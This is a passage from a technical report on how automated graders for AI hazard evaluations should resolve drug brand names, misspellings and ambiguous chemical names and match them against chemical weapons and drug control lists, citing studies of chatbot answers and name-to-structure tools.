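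Manufacturers also change what they sell under a brand name. Kaopectate, a diarrhoea remedy, was named after kaolin and pectin, but the version now sold in the United States contains bismuth subsalicylate. A table that lists only the original ingredients would return the wrong ones for an answer that refers to the current product.

The same brand name can refer to different drugs in different countries. Pharmacy Times (2006) reported that the US drug regulator had found two examples, Flomax and Norpramin. HealthDay described a traveller in Serbia who asked for more of his blood-pressure medicine, Dilacor XR, and received a different heart drug.

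| Brand | Ingredient in the United States | Ingredient elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flomax | Tamsulosin, for an enlarged prostate | Morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory (Italy) |
| Norpramin | Desipramine, an antidepressant | Omeprazole, for stomach ulcers (Spain) |
| Dilacor | Diltiazem, for high blood pressure | Digoxin, a heart drug (Serbia) |

The regulator found 18 foreign brand names that were identical to American ones but used for products with different ingredients, according to HealthDay. Another 105 American names were confusingly similar to foreign ones, according to *Consumers Filling U.S. Prescriptions Abroad May Get the Wrong Active Ingredient*, a notice that the Saudi regulator (SFDA) republished. These counts are about twenty years old, and some of the products have probably changed or disappeared.

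Each entry in a brand table should therefore give the country, the dates when the formula applied, all the active ingredients, and the official record that confirms them. If the question specifies a country, the grader can choose the matching entry. Otherwise it should keep every possible set of ingredients, as it would for any other ambiguous name.

Sometimes an answer gives both a brand name and a generic name. For "Flomax (tamsulosin)", the grader can convert the generic name and use the brand name as a check. In "Zoloft (fluoxetine)", the names conflict, because Zoloft is sertraline. The grader should report the conflict and leave the choice to a reviewer, since either name could be the wrong one.

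### How often chatbots give only the brand

The best figures on brand names in model answers come from *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of mental-health advice. The team gave 41 models 19 case descriptions, each in three versions written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and collected 35,055 free-text answers. They then searched the answers for three drugs under their generic names and their best-known brand names.

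One of the three was lisdexamfetamine (brand name Vyvanse), a controlled stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and binge-eating disorder.

| Who was asking | Answers naming the drug | Answers with only "Vyvanse" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 832 | 65 | 7.8% |
| Caregiver | 480 | 144 | 30.0% |
| Patient | 406 | 134 | 33.0% |
| All | 1,718 | 343 | 20.0% |

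The other two drugs, which are not controlled stimulants, rarely appeared under a brand name alone. Sertraline appeared only as Zoloft in 49 of 5,974 answers (0.8%), and the antipsychotic aripiprazole only as Abilify in 8 of 2,051 (0.4%). An evaluator who tested a grader only on sertraline would have concluded that brand names hardly matter.

A grader that recognized only generic names would find 767 of the 832 answers to clinicians that named lisdexamfetamine, but only 272 of the 406 such answers to patients. The models did name the drug less often to patients, but this grader would exaggerate the difference. Any hazard test that compares how models respond to experts and to laypeople could have the same problem.

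The search matched exact words, so an answer that spelled the generic name as "lisdexamphetamine" beside "Vyvanse" would have counted as brand only. The check was exploratory and covered only three drugs, using American accounts and American English. The results can't predict the rate for another medicine, but the gap between 0.4% and 20% is a good reason to measure the rate for each controlled medicine in a test.

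Flathers and colleagues also compared every treatment in the answers with fixed lists, using a dictionary of generic names, brands, aliases and abbreviations, but only 40.2% matched. Many of the rest were things the lists didn't cover, such as drug classes and support organisations, but some were brand names missing from the dictionary. The team had already reviewed the lists by hand, so even a careful brand table is likely to have gaps.

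### Building a brand list with a language model

A language model can quickly draft a table of brand names. To find Reddit posts about psychiatric drugs, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, took 626 generic names from the nervous-system branch of the WHO's drug classification and asked a model for the brand names of each, in a fixed format that a program could read. They requested only brands "intended for nervous system related illnesses", to exclude brands from other fields that share a name. They also dropped posts that matched only on an ambiguous word such as "lithium".

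The restriction suits a list of psychiatric drugs, where it matches Norpramin to the American antidepressant rather than the Spanish ulcer drug. But a hazard test may cover many kinds of medicine, so it may need both entries. A similar restriction to heart drugs would not separate the two drugs sold as Dilacor, because diltiazem and digoxin are both heart drugs.

The model may also invent brands. Mo and colleagues found that models, including medically tuned and reasoning models, often accept made-up drug names with familiar endings, so using a medical model to write the list doesn't guarantee that the brands are real. Yu and colleagues tested how well models extracted drug names from posts. The best scored 0.969 out of 1, but that score doesn't measure how many of the listed brands were real or how many were missing.

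The model's list is best treated as suggestions. A script can look up each brand in a drug regulator's records and keep it only if the ingredients and country match the record. This removes invented brands but doesn't reveal missing ones. To estimate how many are missing, the evaluator can sample products from the records and count how many the model listed.

### Names in other languages

OPSIN reads some German names by accident, because it treats the final "e" of many English names as optional and German leaves it out. It accepts "pyridin" for "pyridine", but in Lowe's version it failed on "2-Chlorpyridin" because "chlor" wasn't in its vocabulary. When Lowe tried adding it, the English "chloro-" became ambiguous, because it could also mean "chlor" followed by "o-", the prefix for a neighbouring position on a ring. He left the German vocabulary switched off to avoid making clear English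 names ambiguous.

Chemical names in other languages can differ from English names in the order of their parts as well as in vocabulary. In French, for example, formic acid is "acide formique". In a small trial with Chinese, Lowe could replace many English name parts directly with Chinese characters, but the numbers in long carbon chains run from hundreds down to units, the reverse of the English order. He thought it would be neater to translate names into English first, by reordering the words and replacing their parts, than to add support for each language to OPSIN.

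A language model can now do this translation, and OPSIN can then check whether the result is a valid name. Trivial names also need to be looked up in the original language. The WHO publishes its generic names in several languages, which helps with medicines.

The grader should identify the language before correcting spelling. "Benzin" is German for petrol, but it is only two letters away from the English "benzene", which Germans call "Benzol".

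### Stray characters, spaces and hyphens

Two names can look identical on screen but contain different characters. OPSIN standardises some of these characters itself. Lowe and Sayle's program also does this before searching its dictionaries, converting backticks, curly quotation marks and the prime sign to a plain apostrophe, changing "œ" to "oe", and removing formatting tags so that the 2 in H2O is an ordinary digit. For chatbot answers, a grader should also handle the asterisks that mark bold text, and the long dashes and non-breaking hyphens that can replace a plain hyphen.

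Spaces are riskier to change because they can affect a name's chemical meaning. A tool that Lowe built to find names in running text joins "benzene sulfonamide" into one word but leaves "pyridine acetic acid" unchanged. When he tested it on a list of chemicals with stray spaces, it correctly repaired "3, 4-dihydro-2H-1, 4-benzoxazine" but shortened "1, 8- naphthyridine" to "8-naphthyridine", losing a position number. A comma in a list of chemicals may separate two names or two numbers within one name, so the grader should keep the original text beside any repaired version.

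### How spelling correction works

Edit distance, the usual measure of how much two spellings differ, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. "Cloramphenical" is two edits from the antibiotic chloramphenicol, because it lacks the "h" and has an "a" in place of the last "o".

A program finds the distance by filling in a grid. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then:

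`d(i, j) = min( d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c )`

The three terms cover deleting, inserting and replacing a letter, and c is 0 if the two current letters match and 1 if they differ. The distance from an empty word is the number of letters in the other word. A common extension counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit, so "chlorofrom" is one edit from "chloroform".

A dictionary corrector compares a misspelt word with the names in its list and picks the nearest. If several are equally near, it needs another way to choose. NextMove Software's *ChemSpider and CaffeineFix* describes how the chemical database ChemSpider suggests corrections for failed searches. "Pyrole" is one edit from both pyrrole and pyrone, which are different ring compounds, and the software suggests pyrrole because a misspelling of pyrrole is much more likely. A person using the website can ignore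 the suggestion, but if a grader applied it automatically, nobody would check it.

Chemists first wanted such tools for patents. In *Improved chemical text mining of patents using infinite dictionaries*, Sayle, Xie and colleagues wrote that the biggest cause of missed compounds was typographical errors, among which they counted scanning errors and words broken across lines. A model's answer has no scanning errors, so misspellings are probably much rarer. Correcting spelling would therefore help less, and it could still change one chemical into another.

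### Why correction is dangerous in chemistry

In ordinary English, most one-letter mistakes produce a word that doesn't exist. In chemistry, they often produce another chemical.

| Name or part | One letter away | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ethane | Ethene | The two carbons share a double bond, not a single one |
| Ethene | Ethyne | A triple bond replaces the double bond |
| Sulfate | Sulfite | The sulfur has three oxygens, not four |
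| Amino | Imino | The nitrogen has a double bond to its neighbour, not a single one |

If a model writes "ethene" and the reference answer is ethane, the grader should mark the answer wrong. "Ethene" is a valid name for a different compound, and the grader can't distinguish a typo from a chemistry error. A spelling corrector must therefore never use the reference answer as its dictionary, because it would turn near misses into correct answers. Using a control list as the dictionary causes a similar problem, because the corrector would change unlisted names into listed ones.

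Spelling correction can also turn ordinary words into drug names. Sayle and Lowe (2012) list "aspiring" becoming "aspirin", "ability" becoming "Abilify" and "herein" becoming "heroin" in *Advances in Automatic Chemical Spelling Correction*. They kept lists of words to leave uncorrected. A grader can avoid most of these errors by extracting the chemical names from an answer first and correcting only those.

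Sayle and Lowe also measured how correcting names affects the structures OPSIN produces. They ran their program on US patents from the first 28 weeks of 2012, and it corrected 650,005 systematic names. They then gave OPSIN each name before and after correction.

| Result from OPSIN | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A structure only after correction | 270,453 | 41.6% |
| The same structure before and after | 181,693 | 28.0% |
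| No structure before or after | 116,216 | 17.9% |
| Different structures before and after | 69,864 | 10.7% |
| A structure only before correction | 11,779 | 1.8% |

They called the overall effect "overwhelmingly positive", which is fair for patent searching, where the main worry is missing a compound. The results are less reassuring for grading, because OPSIN could already read 263,336 of these names and correction changed the structure for 27% of them. Some of those changes will have fixed real mistakes, but the counts don't show how many. A grader that corrects only names that fail to convert avoids these changes and still gains the 270,453 new structures, though some of those may also be wrong.

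Lowe had tried a more cautious method for OPSIN. His prototype parsed a name up to the point of failure, then looked for a single edit that would produce a piece the grammar allowed there. It replaced a letter only with its neighbours on a US keyboard, so it wouldn't change "amino" to "imino". If several corrections were possible, it chose the piece most common in a set of sample names. It couldn't fix a mistake that came before the point of failure. Lowe shelved it mainly because he doubted it was accurate enough to run unsupervised. The keyboard rule would also make little sense for a language model's misspellings, which don't come from hitting the wrong key.

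Errors in numbers are harder to correct reliably than errors in letters. Sayle and Lowe's program changes "spiro[2.2]hexane" to "spiro[2.3]hexane", because "hex" means six carbons and the digits must add up to one less than that. But the writer may have meant spiro[2.2]pentane and got the word wrong instead. A mistyped CAS number gives a program even less information for choosing a correction. For 7732-18-8, a mistyped number for water, the program offered nine valid alternatives.

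*Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors* cites 3,170 pairs of drug names that look or sound alike, which the United States Pharmacopeia identified from error reports between 2003 and 2006. *Analysis of the use of trade names versus active ingredient names* notes that brand names follow no system. An odd spelling therefore isn't evidence of a mistake, which makes brand names especially hard to correct. Spelling correction also helped less with drug names in Sayle and Lowe's patents, where it accounted for 7% of the drug names found, compared with 16% of the systematic names.

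### A neural model for tidying names

In *Chemical Names Standardization Using Neural Sequence to Sequence Model*, Zhan and Zhao (2019) treated converting non-systematic names to systematic ones as translation, before general-purpose language models could attempt it. They trained a neural network on 384,816 pairs of names collected from chemistry journals. A dictionary corrector fixed the spelling of each part of a name before the name went into the network.

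The combined system produced exactly the right name 54.04% of the time, compared with 49.94% without spelling correction. Spelling correction alone got 2.89% right, because few of the names differed from the systematic form only by a typing error. Allowing the corrector more edits made the results slightly worse, because it began to change words that were already correct.

Zhan and Zhao sorted 100 of the failures by cause. Only one was a pure spelling error, while 33 involved common names, which gave the network no rule to learn. Ten had only one or two wrong characters. In one of these, the network put a bromine atom at position 5 instead of 4, which would be a small mistake in ordinary translation but names a different molecule. The test accepted only exact text matches, so it may also have rejected some valid alternative names.

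The system is out of date, but its mistakes show why a grader should compare structures after any rewriting, because a name that is 98% correct as text can still give the wrong structure.

### When to correct, offer candidates or abstain

A cautious grader could handle a name in this order:

1. Try the name exactly as written. If the parser or a database resolves it, correct nothing.
2. Standardise look-alike characters, remove formatting marks, and try again.
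3. If that fails, collect every known name within one edit from a large general vocabulary, and convert each to a structure.
4. Accept a correction only if all these names give the same structure, the misspelt word has at least eight letters, and the edit changes no digit, bracket or space. Never accept one automatically if it produces a brand name.
5. If there are several structures, or a single one that doesn't meet these conditions, return them as candidates.
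6. If there are none, abstain.

Lowe and Sayle's program has similar settings for each dictionary, including the number of edits allowed and the shortest name it may correct. The eight-letter limit here is only a starting point, and an evaluator should adjust it using saved answers that a chemist has checked.

Suppose a model writes "paracetomol" and the first two steps find no match. Paracetamol is one edit away, the word has eleven letters, and no other common medicine is as close, so the grader corrects the name and records the correction.

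"Sodium sulfete" is one edit from both sodium sulfate and sodium sulfite. The grader returns both as candidates and works out the grade for each. If the reference answer is table salt, both are wrong, so the choice doesn't matter. If the reference is sodium sulfite, the grade depends on which compound the misspelling stands for, so a person has to look at the rest of the answer.

The rule does worse on "asetominafen". Most American readers would recognise it as acetaminophen, their name for paracetamol, but it is five edits from the correct spelling, so the grader abstains. A language model could suggest the right name to a reviewer. Raising the limit to five edits would be a poor fix, because mercaptamine, which treats a rare kidney disease, is four edits from the leukaemia drug mercaptopurine.

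## Names that fit more than one chemical

A correctly spelled name can fit more than one structure. Even a perfect converter can't determine from such a name alone which structure the writer meant. The missing information has to come from a convention or the rest of the answer, and a grader needs a policy for cases where neither shows which structure was meant.

### Six kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Example | What a parser does | What a database does |
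|---|---|---|---|
| Missing brackets or numbers | aminomethylbenzene | Picks one of four structures | Returns every structure that depositors agreed on, or none |
| Missing space | tert-butylacetate | Builds an ester or a charged ion, depending on its rules | Returns whatever depositors attached to that spelling |
| Shared abbreviation | AMP | Fails, unless a developer has added it | Returns one meaning, several or none |
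| Everyday word | mustard | Fails, unless a developer has added it | May filter it out as a plant name |
| Class name | triglyceride | Fails, because there is no single structure to build | Returns nothing, or thousands of compounds |
| No stereochemistry or salt form | tryptophan | Assumes the natural L form | Has separate records for several forms |

The name "aminomethylbenzene" fits four structures. If the amino group is on the methyl group, the compound is benzylamine. If both groups are on the benzene ring, it is one of three toluidines, depending on whether the groups are adjacent, separated by one carbon atom or opposite each other. *Can you help OPSIN with disambiguating chemical names?* (2009), a blog post, uses the similar name "chloroethylbenzene", which fits five structures. PubChem listed all five at the time.

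A name can be ambiguous even when it includes a position number. In "2-chloroethylbenzene", the chlorine may be on carbon 2 of the ring or on carbon 2 of the ethyl group. NameStruct, the current form of Name=Struct, displays only the structure it rates most likely for this name, according to Revvity Signals' *Do you have any additional documentation on Name to Structure?* NameStruct may also note the ambiguity.

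One abbreviation can stand for unrelated compounds. "AMP" can mean ampicillin, but to a biochemist it usually means adenosine monophosphate, one of the building blocks of RNA.

"Mustard" can mean a condiment, a plant or a class of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists several sulfur mustards and nitrogen mustards, so the name doesn't identify one compound even when it refers to a weapon. "Triglyceride" is also a class name, and it covers every combination of glycerol with three fatty acids. In 2013, about 14,000 compounds in the metabolite database HMDB had "triglyceride" as a name.

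Names that omit stereochemistry are harder to notice because they look complete. Kim and colleagues show eight PubChem records that are all tryptophan if software ignores stereochemistry, isotopes and the positions of movable hydrogens. Under IUPAC's rules, a bare amino acid name may mean the L form if the substance came from nature, and an equal mixture of both mirror images if a chemist made it.

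A name may also leave out the salt or the water in a solid. Brecher's example is copper sulfate, which people know as a blue solid. Its CAS number, 7758-98-7, belongs to the dry salt, which isn't blue. The blue crystals contain water and have the number 7758-99-8. Brecher concludes that names identify substances and not structures, so a converter shouldn't infer too much from them.

### How OPSIN adds brackets and spaces

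OPSIN resolves some of these names with rules of thumb, which Lowe tuned by trial and error to choose the most likely meaning in common use.

OPSIN brackets two groups together as one unit when they are directly next to each other and the second can easily carry the first, usually because all the second group's replaceable hydrogens are on one atom. For example, it reads "aminomethylbenzene" as "(aminomethyl)benzene", which has only one possible structure. It doesn't do this if a hyphen separates the groups, so "amino-methylbenzene" can give a different result, even though the hyphen in a chatbot's answer might be only a matter of style.

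OPSIN must also decide what any number or multiplier in front of the pair refers to:

| Name as written | OPSIN's reading | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4-dimethylaminotoluene | 4-(dimethylamino)toluene | The 4 fits the ring but not the amino group |
| 2-aminopropylbenzene | (2-aminopropyl)benzene | The propyl chain has a carbon 2 |
| dimethylaminomethane | (dimethylamino)methane | "Di" applies to the methyl groups |
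| bismethylaminomethane | bis(methylamino)methane | "Bis" normally multiplies a whole unit |

Missing spaces matter most in the names of esters. "Tert-butyl acetate" is a solvent, but without the space, the name strictly means an acetate ion with a tert-butyl group attached to its methyl carbon, which is 3,3-dimethylbutanoate. After looking at patents, Lowe decided that this strict reading was inappropriate for many such names because authors often leave the space out.

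For a name with one attached group, OPSIN 1.2.0 assumed a missing space in three situations:

- The strict reading would leave the group's position open.
- The name began with "mono".
- A straight carbon chain came before "formate", "acetate" or their systematic equivalents.

The third rule covers "ethylethanoate". Read strictly, this name means butanoate, but a chemist who meant butanoate would have written "butanoate". The name "tert-butylacetate" is a borderline case under these rules because tert-butyl is branched. OPSIN's *ReleaseNotes.txt* (2022) records that version 2.0.0 extended the ester reading to more names ending in "acetate". An evaluator should check what the installed version returns for such names.

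If a parser returns the ion, later steps in the grader can hide the mistake. Normalising adds a proton, which turns the ion into an acid with the same formula as the ester, C6H12O2, so a formula check would pass it too. The grader should therefore check for an unexplained charge before normalising the structure.

OPSIN has warned about ambiguous names since version 2.0.0, released in July 2015. Its *README.md* describes a function, `nameAppearsToBeAmbiguous()`, that a grader can call to distinguish this warning from one about ignored stereochemistry. The function is worth using, but it probably doesn't catch every ambiguous name. Once OPSIN has added brackets to "aminomethylbenzene", only one structure remains, so a later check may not trigger a warning. Lowe thought it hard to decide when convention makes a formally ambiguous name clear enough, and a warning for every missing bracket would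 flag many names that chemists understand easily.

OPSIN's rules have changed several times, which is another reason to rerun saved answers after an upgrade. Version 2.5.0 improved the handling of missing spaces in ester names, and 2.6.0 revised the bracket rules. In 2017, OPSIN stopped defaulting to the L form for phenylglycine, and in 2022 it began interpreting "chalcone" specifically as the trans isomer.

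### How often databases disagree about a name

Akhondi and colleagues measured ambiguity in February 2013 data from eight databases. To keep only assigned names, they removed every name that OPSIN or a commercial converter could read.

Within one database, they counted a name as ambiguous if it appeared in records for more than one structure. To compare two databases, they took the names found in both and computed a standard InChI for each structure. A name was ambiguous if the InChIs differed or if either database had several structures for it. Under this strict test, the name of the antibiotic ofloxacin counted as ambiguous because HMDB had two structures for it, even though one matched the structure in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds.

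Within individual databases, 0.1% to 15.2% of names were ambiguous, with a median of 2.5%. Between databases, the range was 17.7% to 60.2% of shared names, with a median of 40.3%. The table shows both measures for the databases that the team paired with PubChem. Within PubChem itself, 1.3% of names were ambiguous.

| Database | Ambiguous within the database | Ambiguous among names shared with PubChem |
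|---|---|---|
| HMDB | 15.2% | 43.3% |
| Therapeutic Target Database | 4.6% | 25.4% |
| ChEMBL | 3.9% | 33.1% |
| NCGC Pharmaceutical Collection | 3.1% | 49.8% |
| ChemSpider | 2.5% | 17.7% |
| ChEBI | 2.0% | 36.9% |
| DrugBank | 0.1% | 46.8% |

The DrugBank row is the most useful for a grader. DrugBank had only 20 ambiguous names of its own, yet 39.4% of the 24,929 names it shared with PubChem were ambiguous within one of the two databases. Nearly all of that ambiguity must have been in PubChem. PubChem's average was only 1.3% because most of its names were catalogue numbers and other codes that appeared once. The names people use for drugs were about thirty times as likely to be ambiguous, and a model is likely to write these names.

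Ignoring stereochemistry reduced the ambiguity between databases more than any other setting, by a median of 13.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points for removing small fragments such as salt ions. Even then, a median of 25.4% of shared names remained ambiguous, so loose matching doesn't solve the problem.

Although databases often disagree, a match between two of them is not necessarily strong evidence, because databases copy from one another. The pair with the least disagreement was PubChem and ChemSpider, which both draw on many other sources. Two databases can also agree because neither contains the other meaning. For example, two drug databases could both give ampicillin for "AMP", but that would not show how a biochemist uses the abbreviation.

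Ambiguity is also different from error, since both meanings of "AMP" are correct and a name attached to only one structure is unambiguous even if that structure is wrong. The team compared a set of ChemSpider records before and after people checked them, and ambiguity fell only from 0.7% to 0.6%. They suggest that the checkers concentrated on whether the structures were correct. The study didn't determine which structures were right, so its figures don't show which databases are more accurate.

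### Newer figures

Of the 7.9 million names that occurred more than once in PubChem's June 2017 data, 900,753 (11.3%) had more than one structure before PubChem's vote among depositors, and 278,025 did afterwards.

The remaining ambiguity was mostly mild. For about 63% of the names that were still ambiguous, the depositors agreed on the connections between atoms but not on stereochemistry or, occasionally, isotopes. For another 34%, they agreed on the main component but not on the salt or mixture. A grader's normalising step can often merge such results.

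The filtered list no longer shows the more serious ambiguity. The vote removed about 227,000 names altogether and reduced 395,914 names from several structures to one. If six out of ten depositors use an abbreviation for one compound, a search returns only that compound, with no sign of what the other four meant. A single search result therefore doesn't prove that a name has only one meaning. For short names and abbreviations, the grader should check the unfiltered list for other meanings.

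Pham, van Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency, Inconsistency, and Ambiguity of Metabolite Names in Biochemical Databases*, studied 11 databases that biologists use to model metabolism. They counted record numbers rather than structures, so some of their results overstate the ambiguity. In Reactome, a database of biological pathways, nearly 30% of names had more than one record, but "water" had 14 partly because each part of the cell had its own. Other names were truly ambiguous. For example, "H" meant both a hydrogen ion and the amino acid histidine in MetaCyc, another pathway database.

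They found that 1.7% of names in HMDB were ambiguous, far below the 15.2% from 2013. The two studies counted different things, so the difference isn't good evidence that HMDB improved. No comparable count of structures across several databases has replaced the 2015 study, but its exact percentages are best treated as historical. The gap between the two kinds of figure is more likely to still hold, because its causes, such as different treatment of stereochemistry, still apply.

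### The common-usage principle

OPSIN's rules and PubChem's vote both favour the usual meaning of a name. Brecher stated this as a principle, which Lowe quotes: "The meaning of logically ambiguous names is determined by common usage". The argument for it depends on four premises:

1. The writer had one particular structure in mind.
2. The writer uses names as most other people do.
3. The developer of the converter knows what most people mean.
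4. A wrong guess costs about the same whichever structure the writer meant.

If all four hold, choosing the most common reading gives the fewest errors possible without more information. They hold reasonably well when a chemist types a name into a drawing program, because the chemist knows which molecule they want and will see at once if the program draws a different one.

A language model may give a vague name because it can't identify the right isomer. If a question asks which xylene has the highest melting point, the answer is para-xylene, and a reply of "xylene" doesn't show that the model can identify it. Converting "xylene" to a specific isomer could give the model credit for the converter's lucky guess.

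The second premise fails when the topic of a question changes what a word usually means. Most people who write "mustard" mean the condiment, but if a question asks which chemical weapon Germany first used at Ypres in 1917, the correct answer "mustard" means the weapon. Suppose that in general use an abbreviation means a harmless compound 95% of the time and a listed one 5% of the time. If the topic of the question multiplies the odds of the listed meaning by 50, they rise from 5:95 to 250:95, which is a probability of about 72%.

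As for the third premise, Lowe based the space rules on patents and found the bracket rule useful for names generated by the program Lexichem. Both sources are reasonable guides to how chemists write, but nobody has shown that the rules fit chatbot answers.

The fourth premise is the weakest. In a membership check, if the grader reads a name as a harmless chemical when the answer refers to a listed one, it misses a match. The opposite mistake produces a false match, which a reviewer can find by checking the flagged answers. Missed matches are harder to find because nobody is likely to check the answers that the grader cleared.

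The principle is still sound for names with missing brackets or spaces, such as "ethylethanoate", when no chemist would use the name for the alternative structure. It is a poor guide to abbreviations, everyday words and class names, where every reading is in normal use by somebody.

### Four policies and what they cost

Suppose a grader checks 100 ambiguous names against a control list. Each name has a common reading that is not on the list and a rarer one that is, and in 20 cases the model's answer refers to the listed chemical. Suppose also that a method for choosing from context picks the right reading 80% of the time, for both listed and unlisted chemicals.

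| Policy | Missed matches | False matches | Names to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most common reading | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the reading from context | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Flag if any reading is listed | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Using the most common reading is easy and repeatable, but in this example it misses every listed chemical. The same could happen with a real list for the name "aminomethylbenzene". OPSIN converts the name to benzylamine, but one of the other three readings is o-toluidine, which the European Union lists as a substance of very high concern because it can cause cancer.

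In this example, choosing from context also produces 20 errors, but only four are missed matches. Sometimes the context alone settles the question. The 2009 post asks whether "2-chloroethylbenzene" is clearer in a list with "3-chloroethylbenzene" and "4-chloroethylbenzene". It probably is, because an ethyl group has only two carbons, so the 3 and 4 must refer to the ring and the 2 most likely does too. An answer may also contain a formula, a CAS number or a description such as "blue crystals".

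A language model can look for such clues, but its accuracy needs testing. When Saadi and Wang gave open models two options for matching a name to a structure, the models were right 56.4% to 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deciding whether "AMP" means an antibiotic or a building block of RNA should be easier, since the surrounding words usually make the subject clear. The grader should therefore give the model short descriptions of the candidates as well as SMILES strings. It should also withhold the reference answer, because a model that has seen it may choose whichever reading makes the answer being graded correct.

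Flagging every name with a listed reading avoids missed matches if the list of readings is complete. It also produces 80 false matches, which would make the tested model look far more dangerous than it is. This policy suits a first screening in which a person checks every flag. The equivalent policy in an equality check accepts an answer if any reading matches the reference. This rewards vague answers and would give "xylene" full marks in the melting-point question.

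Abstaining avoids both kinds of error, but someone has to review the names. At five minutes each, 100 names would take more than eight hours. An evaluator can reduce the work by reviewing only the doubtful cases. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* tested this on chemical reactions that software had extracted from published figures. A separate program estimated the probability that each reaction was correct, and annotators checked the 35% with low or medium scores. They reached 96.6% accuracy in about 4 minutes per figure, compared with 98.4% in 34 minutes for fully manual annotation. The program's scores were also better calibrated than the language model's stated confidence.

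The saving may be smaller for ambiguous names. The program gave a low or medium score to 99% of the reactions with an unresolved part, but to only 86% of those with a structure the software had misread. The misread structures were valid molecules, so they were harder to recognise as mistakes. A wrong reading of an ambiguous name normally gives a valid molecule too.

A grader can combine the policies to limit these drawbacks. As with the candidates for a misspelt name, it needs to choose between readings only if they lead to different grades. If they do, it looks for evidence in the answer and abstains if there isn't enough. For example, if the reference is ampicillin and the answer is "AMP, a penicillin", the grader can choose ampicillin and award the mark. If the answer is only "AMP", and the question doesn't show that it must be an antibiotic, the grader should pass both readings to a reviewer.

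## Matching a structure against control lists

After a grader converts a name to a structure, it can check whether a control list covers that structure. Most lists contain names, CAS numbers and written descriptions of chemical families rather than structures, because governments wrote them for inspectors, customs officers and courts. An evaluator therefore has to convert the list as well as the answer. The list's wording determines which differences between two structures the grader may ignore.

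### How the lists are written

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, while industry makes many of those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. Part A of each schedule lists toxic chemicals and Part B lists their precursors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty and publishes the text. In the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 has entries of four kinds:

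| Kind of entry | Example | What a grader can compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Single chemical | Saxitoxin, a toxin found in shellfish | One structure |
| Heading with a complete list | Sulfur mustards | Nine structures |
| Family entry | The first entry, which gives sarin and soman as examples | A pattern |
| Protein | Ricin | A name or CAS number |

The OPCW's illustrated guide *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) explains that ricin has a separate row because it is too large and intricately folded for an ordinary structural diagram. A converter that returns nothing for "ricin" has not failed, but the grader needs another way to recognise it.

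Family entries are easy to misread. The first entry lists sarin and soman with their CAS numbers, just as the mustard entry lists its nine compounds, but sarin and soman are only examples. A script that copied every CAS number from the page would include both and miss the rest of the family. The US version of the schedules, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, is clearer because it labels such entries "Family" and introduces the names with "Not limited to the following examples".

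The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls, lists precursors individually rather than by family. Its *Export Control List* (2025) names 91, each with a CAS number. The list had 65 in early 2020, before the group added 24 that February. The Australia Group (2026) announced further updates after its June meeting, so an evaluator should download the current version before each test. The Convention's schedules change much less often. *Export Control Handbook for Chemicals* (Arnes Novau, Francescangeli and Sevini, 2025) records one modification since 1997, which added four entries to Schedule 1. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research's *Synoptic table of CW control lists*.

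The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional arms and related goods. Item 7 of its munitions list (ML7) covers chemical agents. Costanzi Research's annotated copy, *Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List 7 (ML7) Chemicals*, shows that ML7 includes everything in Schedule 1 of the Convention, one incapacitating agent from Schedule 2, and some defoliants and riot control agents outside the schedules. The most recent version listed on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page was agreed at the 2025 plenary meeting.

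The name and CAS number in an official entry can refer to different chemicals. ML7 describes the defoliant Agent Orange as a mixture of two acids, but the CAS number beside it belongs to a mixture of their butyl esters. A grader that converts the name therefore gets different structures from one that looks up the number. Removing salts doesn't make the structures match, because the butyl groups are attached by covalent bonds rather than held by electrical charge, so the evaluator has to store both the acids and the esters.

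National drug schedules mostly list drugs by name, with legal wording that extends the entries to related forms. Many headings in the US schedules, for example, cover each drug's "salts, isomers, and salts of isomers". Drug laws can also control a whole family, as US law has done permanently since 2025 for fentanyl-related substances, which it defines by possible changes to fentanyl's structure. Under the US rule on analogues, a court can also treat an unlisted drug as a listed one if the two are substantially similar and the unlisted one is intended for human consumption. This can't be determined from the structure alone, because it depends on legal judgement and intent.

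A chemical may be on several lists. Arnes Novau and colleagues collected the European Union's export rules on chemicals in a handbook, which has about 2,100 chemicals but 3,700 entries. The grader should therefore report the list and the entry it matched, since "controlled" alone could mean anything from a chemical weapon to a drug precursor. According to the handbook, a chemical that isn't in it may still be subject to export rules.

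### Why an absent name or number proves little

Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2020), in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents*, make the same point about control lists in general. They were writing about customs officers, who have to decide quickly whether a chemical on a shipping form is on a list. Their argument has three parts:

1. The lists usually give one name per entry, but a chemical has many names. If a name isn't on the list, it may be a synonym of one that is.
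2. A CAS number avoids the problem of synonyms, but salts, stereoisomers and isotopically labelled forms of a chemical have their own numbers. If a number isn't on the list, it may belong to a variant of a listed chemical.
3. A family entry gives neither a name nor a number for most of its members.

They illustrate the first two parts with one precursor on the Australia Group's list. They show four names for it, and a search of the CAS registry returned nine records, each with its own number, for the chemical, its salts, a metal complex and labelled forms. The current list has two of those numbers, so a program that only looked up numbers would miss the other seven, even though under the list's notes it also covers the labelled forms.

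This single example was chosen to make a point and doesn't show how often lookups fail in practice. Few models are likely to answer with an isotopically labelled salt. Synonyms are a more realistic problem for a grader. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) shows 11 names for another listed precursor and notes that there are more.

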